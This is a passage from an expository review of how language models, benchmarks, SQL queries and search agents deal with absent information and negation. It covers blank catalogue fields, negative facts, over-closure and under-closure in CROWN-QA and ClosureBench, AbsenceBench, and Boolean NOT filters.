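Product catalogues seem better suited to absence constraints because they have a separate field for each feature, but sellers do not always fill these fields in. *Attribute Extraction from Product Titles in eCommerce* (More, 2016) explains that a shop such as Walmart wants to add products quickly and may not require a value for every field, so a large share of new products arrive with some fields blank. In one example, a T-shirt has "Deep Red" in its title but nothing in its colour field, so it disappears from the results when a shopper filters for red.

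With an exclusion, a blank can cause the opposite error. Suppose three shirts have nothing in the "pattern" field:

| Shirt | Why the field is blank | What the blank means |
|---|---|---|
| White shirt | The seller leaves it blank for shirts with no pattern | no |
| Shirt from a wholesaler's list | The seller has not seen the shirt | unknown |
| Pinstriped shirt | The seller skipped an optional field | not entered |

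The catalogue stores all three shirts the same way, so no rule for blanks can get all three right. A filter for shirts without stripes returns all of them if it accepts blanks, including the pinstriped one, and none of them if it rejects blanks, not even the white one.

A blank brand field is similarly ambiguous. As More notes, many clothes and pieces of jewellery are generic or unbranded, so a blank for a scarf may mean either that it has no brand or that nobody entered one.

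More's program fills in missing values by extracting them from product titles. It can recover a stated brand or colour, but the title of a white shirt will rarely say that the shirt has no stripes. Catalogues can avoid some of the problem by giving absence a positive name, such as "solid" for a shirt with no pattern or "unbranded" for a scarf with no brand. A seller still has to choose that value, and it would be impractical to create a separate name for every ingredient missing from a dish.

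### Models that know a fact and write the opposite

Language models can have information about an absence and still fail to use it when they write. *Say What You Mean!* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 4,000 everyday facts, half of them negative, such as that lions do not live in the ocean. For each fact, the models had to answer a yes-or-no question, such as "Do lions live in the ocean?", and write a short, factual sentence from keywords, such as "lion, located at, ocean".

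The scores below are percentages, with ten solved examples in each prompt:

| Model | Negative facts, yes-or-no question | Negative facts, written sentence | Positive facts, written sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) | 80.8 | 28.2 | 97.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 84.7 | 61.4 | 88.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 91.1 |
| ChatGPT (early 2023) | 85.7 | 78.4 | 90.4 |

All four models did better on negative facts when they answered a question than when they wrote a sentence. A model might answer "no" when asked whether lions live in the ocean, and then write "Lions live in the ocean". The gap was about 53 points for Flan-T5 and 23 for text-davinci-002, but only 6 for text-davinci-003 and 7 for ChatGPT, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

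The keywords may have caused some of the errors, since a list of related words can look like a request to connect them. Chen and colleagues checked this by using keywords in the yes-or-no task and questions in the sentence-writing task. Keywords lowered text-davinci-002's yes-or-no accuracy by only about 4 points, which suggests that it could interpret them. When it wrote a sentence in answer to a question, its accuracy on negative facts rose almost to the yes-or-no level. It seems to have used its knowledge more reliably when the prompt raised the possibility that the statement was false. A model that lists birds without wings from memory gets no such prompt for each bird unless it generates one.

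Arnaout and Razniewski (2023), in *Can large language models generate salient negative statements?*, gave models more freedom. They asked for lists of true and interesting negative statements about 50 subjects, half of them particular people, places or organisations and half everyday concepts such as jogging. An expert then judged whether the first five statements about each subject were correct:

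| Source of the statements | Correct | False | Ambiguous | Positive in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with similar entities | 75% | 13% | 12% | 0% |
| Crowd workers | 69% | 5% | 12% | 14% |
| ChatGPT with examples | 66% | 17% | 10% | 7% |
| ChatGPT without examples | 60% | 10% | 19% | 11% |
| Alpaca-13B with examples | 47% | 38% | 4% | 10% |

The last column counts statements that contain a negative word but do not deny anything useful, such as the claim that Michael Jordan "didn't only play basketball". People wrote more of these than ChatGPT did, and their overall scores were close, so part of the difficulty lies in the task. ChatGPT's false statements are more worrying for list queries, because they say that something lacks a feature it has. Alpaca, a smaller model, made such errors much more often.

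ChatGPT also had more trouble with everyday concepts than with particular entities. When given no examples, it got 72% of its first statements about everyday concepts right, but only 50% of its first five. For particular entities, both figures were 71%. This may be because people write more about what a famous person failed to do than about what jogging lacks, but Arnaout and Razniewski did not test this explanation.

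### Does scarce text cause the errors?

The simplest explanation for these errors is that models learn little about absence because people write little about it. Parts of this explanation rest on measurements, but the causal link is mostly inferred.

Chen and colleagues measured a related effect by counting how often the words in each fact appeared together in Wikipedia and another collection of sentences. The three best models in that comparison did worst on the negative facts whose words appeared together most often, and best on the positive facts whose words did. For example, "worm" and "bird" often occur in the same sentence, and models tended to write that worms can eat birds. This is a correlation, and the collections were not the models' training data, but it fits the idea that models treat words that often appear together as belonging together.

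The researchers also blame reporting bias, but they tested this only by changing the prompt. When more of the solved examples in the prompt were negative, text-davinci-002 wrote more negative sentences and got more of the negative facts right. Examples can therefore shift a model's tendencies, but this result doesn't show that a lack of negative sentences in training created those tendencies.

Kamath and colleagues came closer to testing the link, though with models that match text to images. They showed each model a photo of an object and four captions, each saying the object was "not" something. Only one was true, so guessing would score 25%. Five sizes of OpenCLIP scored between 11.5% and 13.2%. They fell below chance because they tended to ignore "not" and choose a caption naming a feature the object had. GPT-4o scored 22.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0% and OpenAI's o1 64.7%, while people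 scored 100%.

OpenCLIP's error rate on this test stayed near 87% across versions trained on 80 million to 2 billion captions. More captions of the same kind repeat the same omissions. Models whose training data contained more negation did better. Molmo, with negation in an estimated 3.2% of its training data, scored about 38% to 41%, and LLaVA-1.5, with 1.4%, scored 28% to 33%. But these two models differ in many other ways.

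A controlled experiment would add statements of absence to one model's training data and leave them out of another's. Kamath and colleagues ran this kind of experiment only for counting. Extra counting examples raised LLaVA's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%. They infer that negation would respond similarly. The extra negation training described earlier raised BERT's reading scores by a few points, but those scores measured understanding of "not", and a model can understand the word without having learned which dishes lack nuts.

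There is also evidence that models can learn facts people seldom state. In books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", because writers have little reason to mention the usual colour. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of 521 objects. Choosing the colour that appeared most often beside each object's name in books gave a correct answer for 36% of the objects. RoBERTa-large, a small model, did about as well at 38%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, reached 63% when given five examples, and PaLM, with 540 billion, reached 65%. For objects with only one typical colour, both larger models got more than 80% right.

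This is good evidence that larger models do more than copy the frequencies in their training text. It is weaker evidence about how they handle absence, because colour is an unusually easy case. A model that has learned that bananas are typically yellow can infer that they are not typically blue or any other colour. Ingredients do not exclude each other, so a model that has learned that a sauce contains peppers cannot infer from this whether it also contains almonds.

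### The bias towards "no"

If models simply copied the positive slant of their training text, they should say "yes" too often when asked whether something has a feature. Several studies have found the reverse. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, examined this tendency in GPT-4o, from August 2024, and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked each question in two forms, one answered with "yes" or "no" and one answered by choosing between two statements. For each form, they calculated:

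Δ = accuracy when the right answer is "no" − accuracy when it is "yes"

negative bias score = ½ × (Δ for yes-or-no questions − Δ for the choice of statements)

Suppose a model gets 80% of the "no" cases and 60% of the "yes" cases right in the first form, and 72% and 68% in the second. The two values of Δ are 0.20 and 0.04, so its bias score is 0.08. A positive score means the model leans further towards the negative answer when it has to write the word "no".

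The bias towards "no" was strongest when a model lacked the knowledge to answer. Across four models and seven sets of questions, the bias score was positive in 24 of 28 such cases. GPT-4o was more biased than Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, so greater size alone does not remove the bias. Chen and colleagues found no consistent lean towards "no" in their yes-or-no results, but their questions covered everyday facts that the models mostly knew.

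Giving the models a relevant text reduced the bias, as did letting them say a question was unanswerable. With that option, GPT-4o changed 62% of its wrong "no" answers and 55% of its right ones on questions where it lacked the knowledge. Many of the right answers had probably been guesses too. But Qwen2.5-7B withdrew 60% of its correct "no" answers even on questions where it had shown it knew the answer. Asking models to reason step by step increased the bias in most cases, although it helps with many other tasks.

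For an absence constraint, the error this bias would cause depends on how the check is worded. If the question is "Does this dish contain nuts?", an unsupported "no" lets the dish through. This is *over-closure*, answering "no" or "it has none" when the evidence is too incomplete to show it. If the question is "Is this dish free of nuts?", an unsupported "no" removes a dish that may be safe. Song and colleagues did not test pairs of questions like these, but they found that the bias follows the word "no" more than its meaning, which suggests that a model could answer "no" to both questions about the same plate of leeks with romesco.

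## When does finding no mention show that something is absent?

A full allergen list that doesn't mention nuts is stronger evidence that a dish contains none than a short description that doesn't mention them. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROWN-QA, a test of how well language models distinguish such cases.

### The completeness rule

Their rule sets two conditions for answering "no" when a source does not mention something. The source must be complete for whatever it covers, and it must cover everything the question asks about. Let Q be the scope of the question and E the scope of the source:

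answer "no" only if the source is complete for E and Q ⊆ E

If either condition fails, the answer is "unknown". The researchers' example asks whether any paper at MLConf 2024, an invented conference, had a title containing "calibrated retrieval". Three sources list exactly the same titles, and none of the titles contains the phrase:

| Source | Complete for what it covers? | Covers the whole conference? | Answer |
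|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | no | yes | unknown |
| Official index of all titles | yes | yes | no |
| Official index of main-track titles | yes | no | unknown |

The main-track index is the easiest to misread because it is official and complete for that track, but a matching paper could still be in another track. Similarly, an allergen list for a restaurant's main menu doesn't show which allergens are in the daily specials.

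The source must also fully cover what the question asks about. The full index shows that no title contains "calibrated retrieval", but a paper on that subject could use other words in its title. The rugby shirt listed as "hooped" poses the same problem.

Applying the closed-world assumption to an incomplete source can greatly change the results. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and compared claims in them with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims about subjects it covers, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle the other 30.5%. Treating every unsettled claim as false would have raised the measured error rate from 1.2% to nearly 32%. Some of the unsettled claims may well be false, but the lack of a mention in Wikipedia does not show which ones.

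### How often models answer "no" too soon

CROWN-QA's main part has 2,500 pairs of generated examples about subjects such as student records, grant rules and drug safety. Both examples in a pair have the same question and the same facts, and the facts don't mention the thing the question is about. In one example, the source is complete for the question, so the answer is "no". In the other, the source is partial or complete only for a different scope, so the answer is "unknown".

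Besides over-closure, the researchers measured the opposite error, *under-closure*, which is answering "unknown" when the evidence justifies "no". A model that always answered "no" would have an over-closure rate of 100% and an under-closure rate of zero.

Min and colleagues tested three small models with several prompts. The table shows how often each model made each error, in percent:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B: over | under | Gemma-4-12B: over | under | Claude Haiku 4.5: over | under |
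|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37 | 22 | 76 | 1 | 41 | 12 |
| States the rule | 27 | 13 | 45 | 5 | 13 | 20 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28 | 4 | 25 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| Rule, with "unknown" if in doubt | 13 | 31 | 31 | 7 | 12 | 22 |
| Rule, with a second check | 9 | 42 | 52 | 2 | 17 | 13 |

With the plain prompt, every model wrongly answered "no" more often than it wrongly answered "unknown". That prompt named the two labels without explaining when to use them, so some of the errors may come from misunderstanding the labels. When the prompt stated the rule for using them, all three models wrongly answered "no" less often.

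The errors depended heavily on how the text indicated what the source covered. Some examples stated outright that a list was complete or partial, and others paraphrased this. A third group only implied it through the type of source, such as by attributing the same three paper titles to either "the master index" or "the highlights digest" of a conference. A fourth group mentioned a complete source without indicating that the list shown was complete.

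These are the percentages of complete and partial pairs for which the models got both answers right when they had the rule and reasoned step by step:

| How the text indicates coverage | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States it | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| Paraphrases it | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Implies it by the type of source | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Mentions a complete source misleadingly | 33 | 62 | 76 |

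Across the four main prompts, the models recognised implied incompleteness in 0% to 28% of cases and gave the right answer for implied completeness in 82% to 100%. Min and colleagues conclude that models often recognise when a source is implicitly complete. A simpler explanation, which would produce similar scores, is that the models answer "no" unless the text contains a warning that something is missing. Gemma's scores fit this explanation exactly with three of the four prompts, at 100% on the complete sources and 0% on the partial ones.

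The study reports no human baseline, and readers might disagree about whether some of the source types, such as an "activity feed", are partial. But a highlights digest by definition leaves things out, and the models did badly on all four types of partial source.

### Why better prompts often exchange one error for the other

A prompt can make a model less likely to answer "no" without making it better at telling a complete source from a partial one. When the researchers told Qwen to answer "unknown" if in doubt, its over-closure rate fell by 14 points, but its under-closure rate rose by 17. A second check moved Qwen further in the same direction but made Gemma answer "no" more often.

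This trade-off can still be worthwhile for someone with a nut allergy, who would rather miss a few safe dishes than eat a dangerous one. A researcher compiling a full list might instead accept some wrong entries to avoid missing correct ones.

Prompting did more than trade one kind of error for the other. Compared with the plain prompt, the rule and step-by-step reasoning together cut the average of the two error rates from 29% to 16% for Qwen, from 38% to 15% for Gemma and from 26% to 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers' conclusion that prompting redistributes errors instead of removing them therefore seems too strong, at least where the text states what the source covers. Adding reasoning to the rule raised Qwen's accuracy by 35 points on openly partial sources, but lowered it by 4 points on implicitly partial ones and by 11 on sources with the wrong scope.

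To locate the mistakes, another prompt had each model write down the scope of the question, then what the source covered, and then whether the source was complete for the question. When the final judgment was wrong, the first mistake was in the description of the source in 45% to 72% of cases, depending on the model. Explaining the rule again does little to help a model that has already mistaken a highlights digest for a full list.

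### Real proceedings and drug labels

Min and colleagues also made 533 sets of examples from real documents. The question in each set is whether an exact phrase appears in a document or collection, and it is paired in turn with a complete source, a narrower one and a partial one.

About half the sets use conference proceedings from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. The complete source lists every title in two collections, the narrower source lists every title in one of them, and the partial source lists some titles from both.

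The others use drug labels from DailyMed, a US government database. One question asks whether Section 5 of the atropine label contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The complete source is the whole section, and the narrower one is a single subsection. The partial source is the label's highlights, which include a warning that they omit some of the information needed to use the drug.

These are the percentages of correct answers when the models had the rule and reasoned step by step:

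| Source | Right answer | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceedings, both collections | no | 88.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Proceedings, one collection | unknown | 99.6 | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| Proceedings, selected titles | unknown | 66.5 | 3.4 | 27.8 |
| Drug label, whole section | no | 94.8 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Drug label, one subsection | unknown | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
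| Drug label, highlights | unknown | 97.4 | 100.0 | 85.0 |

The models handled the highlights far better than the selected titles, probably because the highlights include a warning that they are incomplete. But the two kinds of document also differ in other ways.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the results varied widely between models. Given only the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about proceedings, even with the complete source, and Gemma answered "no" to nearly all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the drug-label highlights as incomplete only 20% of the time, despite the warning. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore be useless with another.

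### When the prompt states which records are complete

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives each model an instruction on how to treat missing facts and tests whether the model follows it, so the model doesn't need to judge a source.

In one scenario, a piece of software called Service F has passed its tests. A service may go into use if it has passed its tests and has approval, but the record does not mention approval. The model must decide whether Service F may go into use:

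| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| Open-world: missing facts are unknown | unknown |
| Closed-world: missing facts are false | no |
| Mixed, with permission to go into use among the complete records | no |
| Mixed, with permission to go into use not among them | unknown |

The mixed rule is a form of the partial closed-world assumption.

The test presents 320 scenarios under all three rules, which makes 960 questions. In 192 scenarios the answer depends on the rule, and in the other 128 the stated facts settle it. A model that always treated missing facts as unknown would get 384 answers right where the facts settle the matter, 192 under the open-world rule and 96 under the mixed rule. That makes 672 of 960, or 70%, even though the model ignores the instructions. The researchers therefore also report how often a model gets all three versions right in the scenarios where the rule matters:

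| Model | All questions | All three versions right | Mixed rule, answer is "no" | Mixed rule, answer is "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |

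The most common error on *ClosureBench* is under-closure, the reverse of CROWN-QA's main result. Mistral Medium and the two DeepSeek models never treated an incomplete record as complete, but they often answered "unknown" when the prompt had declared the relevant record complete. The two studies used different models, and *ClosureBench* presents its facts as a formal list with rules of logic, which may encourage caution. A model's tendency to say "no" too soon on one task is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another. In a search for dishes without nuts, a model that made the *ClosureBench* error would leave out dishes that a complete allergen list showed were nut-free.

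Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the questions are clear and that an older model can answer them. Meta released Maverick in 2025, before either DeepSeek V4 model.

Belardinelli and colleagues also had the models choose whether to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. Mistral Medium and the DeepSeek models asked for more information in 21% to 23% of the cases where a complete record justified a denial. In another version, the models had one complete source and one partial source. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a gap in the partial source as a "no" in 30% of the relevant cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro never did this, but it failed to draw a justified "no" from the complete source in 14%.

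In a third version, the list of complete records became shorter partway through a conversation. "No" was still the right answer when the shorter list covered the question. In those cases, Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" 97% of the time, compared with 4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The researchers generated all the scenarios from templates and always stated which records were complete. The scores therefore show how well models apply the completeness rule, but not how well they handle the harder task of judging whether a source is complete.

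### Noticing what someone has removed

A model may also have all the evidence it needs and still overlook what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines, a task that a short computer program could do perfectly. If the original is "117, 121, 125, 129" and the copy is "117, 125, 129", the answer is 121.

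The test has 4,302 examples made from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. These are the F1 scores of five models:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 |
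| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Finding added lines was much easier. Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into poems and code changes, and three models, including Llama 4 Maverick, scored nearly 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code.

They suggest that the cause is attention, which copies information between tokens. Attention can select the tokens of an added line, but a removed line leaves no tokens in the copy to select. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" in each gap. The average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick.

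The improvement fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. The markers also showed the models where each gap was and how many lines they had to find, which would help even if attention handled gaps well. The missing lines are still in the original text, so the models have something to attend to. They may instead struggle to compare hundreds of lines one by one.

Newer scores also suggest that models can sometimes detect gaps. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on reproducing published tests, reports that Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. On code changes it scored only 23.4 or 44.7, depending on which of two procedures the researchers used to rebuild the test from the original paper. The model was released in 2025, so these scores also don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

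Llama 4 Maverick did almost perfectly on *ClosureBench* but poorly here, so applying a rule about missing facts and spotting a missing line are evidently different skills. Comparing two texts is also easier than noticing an omission without an original to compare against. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines models that look for errors in medical notes written by AI. A verification panel upheld 32% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6% of the suspected omissions. The paper attributes this partly to the lack of text to cite as evidence of an omission. Markers could not help, because placing them would require already knowing what was missing.

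### Searching in the right places

An *agent*, a model that can use tools such as search, has to judge the coverage of its own searches. What it can conclude from a search depends on how the tool works:

| Search result | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A full list with no match | the item is not on the list |
| The top 20 results with no match | nothing certain about the remaining documents |
| Only the first match | at least one match exists, but there may be others |
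| An error message | nothing |

Several recent design proposals distinguish failing to find something from showing that it is absent. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) requires business agents to record an empty result separately from a failed search, and treats an empty result as a "no" only if the source's coverage justifies it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) allows a check of every recorded action to establish that an agent never used a certain tool, but does not allow an exploratory search with no matches to do so. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) points out that a tool may return only the first match even though its description suggests a full list. An agent that trusts the description then cannot tell that its evidence is incomplete.

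*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) measures whether an agent looks in the right places before it answers "no". The test uses a simulated company with nine information systems, including email, a chat service and an internal wiki. The 39 questions in this part of the test ask whether something happened, such as whether anyone wrote a report after an incident. Each question has a list, hidden from the agent, of places it should check. The answer counts for 30% of the score and the search for 70%.

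In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was asked whether a wiki page involving an employee called Jamie had been created on a certain day. It answered that no such page existed and named a page by a colleague instead. The page did exist, but the agent had never opened it. Flynt showed the question and answer to two other models, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, which rated the answer 0.9 and 0.85 out of 1. Neither had a record of the searches, so they could judge only how plausible the answer sounded.

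DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 14 of the 39 questions correctly with search tools (an average score of 0.359) and 19 without them (0.487). A difference of five questions could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that searching made the answers worse and better evidence that it did not help. The questions were balanced between things that had happened and things that had not, so an agent that always answered "no" would have been right about half the time.

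This way of scoring searches works only where someone knows in advance where each kind of record belongs, as in Flynt's simulation.

### When searches return nothing useful

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) provides stronger evidence that failed searches can do harm. The researchers used difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents and removed every document that supported the right answer. What remained was either irrelevant or misleadingly similar to the missing evidence. They compared the agents' results with the same models' answers from memory, counting a question as correct if any of four attempts was right:

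| Model | From memory, no search | Search with the evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with search than without it. The researchers also traced how agents searched when the evidence was available. In more than half of the searches, the key information came from the model's own guesses rather than from documents it had found. When an agent did retrieve supporting evidence, it used it less than a third of the time. The researchers conclude that agents search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and search without direction when they find no confirmation.

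The experiment does not show why the agents gave up correct answers. An agent may have treated the lack of support as evidence against its answer, which would be a form of over-closure, or it may have followed a misleading document to a different answer. Some agents may have reported that they found nothing, which the scoring counts as wrong even though the collection no longer contained the evidence. For someone asking whether a dish is free of nuts, "I could not find out" would be a better answer than a guess.

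## How much do structured queries and item-by-item checks help?

When a database holds the facts needed to answer a question about absence, a program can compute the set difference exactly. For example, it can take all rockets and remove those that Boeing made. The answer still depends on how complete the records are.

### Writing an exclusion as a database query

Suppose a database has one table that lists three rockets (Saturn V, Ariane 5 and Delta IV) and another that lists their makers:

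| rocket | company |
|---|---|
| Saturn V | Boeing |
| Saturn V | Douglas |
| Ariane 5 | ArianeGroup |

In SQL, the standard language for such databases, a request for rockets not made by Boeing can look like this:

```
SELECT name FROM rockets
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM makers
  WHERE makers.rocket = rockets.name
  AND makers.company = 'Boeing')
```

The database checks the rockets one at a time. For Saturn V, the inner query finds a row with Boeing, so the database drops that rocket. The inner query finds no such row for Ariane 5, so the database keeps it. Delta IV has no row at all, so the inner query finds nothing and the database keeps it too.

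Keeping Delta IV is a mistake, because Boeing developed it. The query returns every rocket with no recorded link to Boeing, which is a closed-world answer. (A simpler query for rockets with a maker other than Boeing would be worse, since Saturn V would pass because of its Douglas row.)

One precaution is to require at least one recorded maker and list the remaining rockets as unknown. Delta IV would then be listed as unknown, but the precaution fails when a record is only partly filled in. In Shim and colleagues' main example for NestKGQA, the data list Lockheed Martin as the maker of the Delta rocket, so Delta counts as a correct answer to a question about rockets not made by Boeing. But Boeing built Delta rockets for years after it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

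Empty values cause a different problem. SQL marks them as NULL, and comparing anything with NULL gives "unknown" instead of true or false. This matters for another common way to write the query:

```
SELECT name FROM rockets
WHERE name NOT IN (
  SELECT rocket FROM makers
  WHERE company = 'Boeing')
```

With the table above, this returns the same two rockets. Now suppose someone adds a row for Boeing but leaves the rocket's name empty. The inner query then returns Saturn V and NULL, and the test for Ariane 5 becomes:

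(Ariane 5 ≠ Saturn V) and (Ariane 5 ≠ NULL) = true and unknown = unknown

SQL keeps a row only if the condition is true, so it drops Ariane 5. It drops every other rocket too, so one empty cell makes the whole result empty. NOT EXISTS avoids this because the row with no name doesn't match any rocket.

The empty result makes some sense, since the unnamed rocket could be Ariane 5. But NOT IN treats a missing row as a "no" and an empty cell as "unknown", so it doesn't consistently follow either the closed-world or the open-world rule. Similarly, a product filter written as "pattern is not striped" will drop every shirt with a blank pattern field unless the programmer handles blanks separately.

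### Can a model write the query?

Shim and colleagues' system, CUCKOO, turns questions into database queries with the help of GPT-3.5-turbo:

1. The model lists the conditions in the question and the role of each one.
2. It drafts a query in a notation similar to the programming language Python. Each step that follows a relation, such as "produced by", has a switch that turns it into an exclusion.
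3. The system replaces the names in the draft with entities and relations from Freebase. It uses the database's schema, which specifies what kinds of thing each relation can connect, to rule out combinations that make no sense.
4. It converts the result into SPARQL, a query language for linked facts, and runs it. If nothing comes back, the model gets one chance to rewrite the draft.

The table compares the F1 scores, in percent, of CUCKOO and four other systems that write database queries. The first three systems learn from examples in the prompt, and the version with six drafts takes a majority vote. The last two were trained on full training sets.

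| System | GrailQA, six drafts | NestKGQA, one draft | NestKGQA, six drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KB-BINDER | 54.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| KB-Coder | 56.3 | 21.7 | 24.4 |
| CUCKOO | 64.2 | 20.3 | 26.2 |
| TIARA (trained) | 81.9 | 0.0 | – |
| SG-KBQA (trained) | 88.5 | 2.3 | – |

With six drafts, CUCKOO has the best score on questions with exclusions, but with one draft it scores slightly below KB-Coder. CUCKOO takes 38 seconds per question, compared with 24 for KB-Coder. The two trained systems do very well on ordinary questions but almost completely fail on NestKGQA. Most older query notations have no clear way to express a negative condition, which may explain part of that failure.

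Answering from memory, GPT-3.5-turbo got 5.4% of the NestKGQA questions exactly right, so database access seems to help a lot. F1 gives partial credit, but CUCKOO's F1 on GrailQA was only about two points above its exact-match score, so the difference in scoring probably explains little of the gap.

CUCKOO's score of 26.2 is still low for a system that can look up every fact. Matching words to the database is a large part of the difficulty. Without the schema in step 3, the score fell to 16.3. KB-Coder made another kind of error on the paper's question about a unit of time outside the International System of Units. It returned the correct answer, Planck time, but also three units that belong to the system.

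Exclusions also make some errors harder to notice. If a query for rockets made by Boeing uses the wrong relation or misspells the company's name, it will usually return nothing, which is a sign of an error. With the same mistake inside NOT EXISTS, the query excludes nothing and returns a long, plausible list that includes Boeing's rockets. CUCKOO's second attempt cannot catch this, because it runs only when the result is empty.

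Models translate questions into structured queries much more reliably when the prompt contains all the facts. In *PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), models translated logic puzzles into Prolog, a programming language that treats a statement as false if it cannot be proved. On 400 puzzles, GPT-4.1 got 76% right when it answered directly and 100% when it wrote a Prolog program. The reasoning model o4-mini got 99.8% without Prolog but took 11 seconds per puzzle, compared with 4 for GPT-4.1 with Prolog. On a harder set, o4-mini scored 94% and GPT-4.1 with Prolog scored 99%.

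The strongest models have less to gain from this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.8% of the 400 puzzles right without Prolog or extended reasoning. Bao and colleagues likewise found that a logic solver partly helped weaker models, while two frontier models made no errors without one. The puzzles also don't require a model to find the right relation in a huge database or depend on incomplete records, which are the main difficulties of NestKGQA.

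### Boolean filters for search agents

Most web pages are not in a database of facts, but a search tool can still filter them by their words. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Sieve, a search tool that lets an agent combine words with AND, OR and NOT and apply each condition to a particular field, such as the title or the section headings. For example, it can look for heatwave plans that mention school closures but do not have "workplace safety" in the title.

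Sieve first removes every page that fails the conditions, then ranks the rest using only the positive words. This avoids the attraction described earlier, because the ranker never receives the name of the unwanted thing. The agent sees each result's title, section headings and a 25-word extract, and can open one section without reading the whole page.

The researchers tested Sieve with Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, an open-weight research agent, on three sets of questions. HotpotQA and MuSiQue require linking facts from several Wikipedia articles, and BrowseComp-Plus has harder research questions over about 100,000 web pages. The table gives the share of correct answers and the average number of tokens per question:

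| Questions | Best system that opens whole pages | Opens sections, no Boolean filter | Sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 43.7% (20,000) | 40.5% (14,000) | 45.3% (14,000) |
| MuSiQue | 26.1% (43,000) | 24.6% (23,000) | 29.2% (21,000) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 36.5% (58,000) | 34.9% (35,000) | 37.2% (46,000) |

The middle column uses the same ranking method as Sieve, so it best indicates the filter's effect, a gain of 2 to 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the instructions, because only the agents with the filter received a manual on writing queries. Most of the token savings come from opening sections instead of whole pages.

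These results provide little evidence about NOT. Agents used Boolean operators on 34% to 44% of the questions, but Wang and colleagues did not report NOT separately or test its effect. One logged query, "Splendor NOT American", applied the exclusion to titles and body text and matched 33 pages. Another, for pages with "Iraq" but not "Iraq War" in the title, matched none.

When a query matches nothing, Sieve relaxes it. It first looks for pages that meet some of the conditions, and if there are none, it ranks the whole collection by the positive words alone. This final step ignores exclusions, so a search for Iraq that excludes the Iraq War could still return pages about the war. Sieve relaxed 37% to 54% of searches. Removing the fallback lowered accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 37.2% to 30.8%, so it is useful overall, but an agent that must enforce an exclusion has to check the fallback results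 again.

A NOT filter has the same weakness as the similarity penalties described earlier, because it matches words regardless of how the page uses them. "Dishes NOT nuts" keeps the leeks with romesco and rejects a dish labelled "contains no nuts". A penalty would only move the safe dish down the list, but NOT removes it, so no later check can recover it. Applying the filter only to an ingredients field would keep a dish described as "nut-free" elsewhere on the page, but would still let the romesco dish through if the field lists the sauce by name.

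### What an accurate checker can and cannot fix

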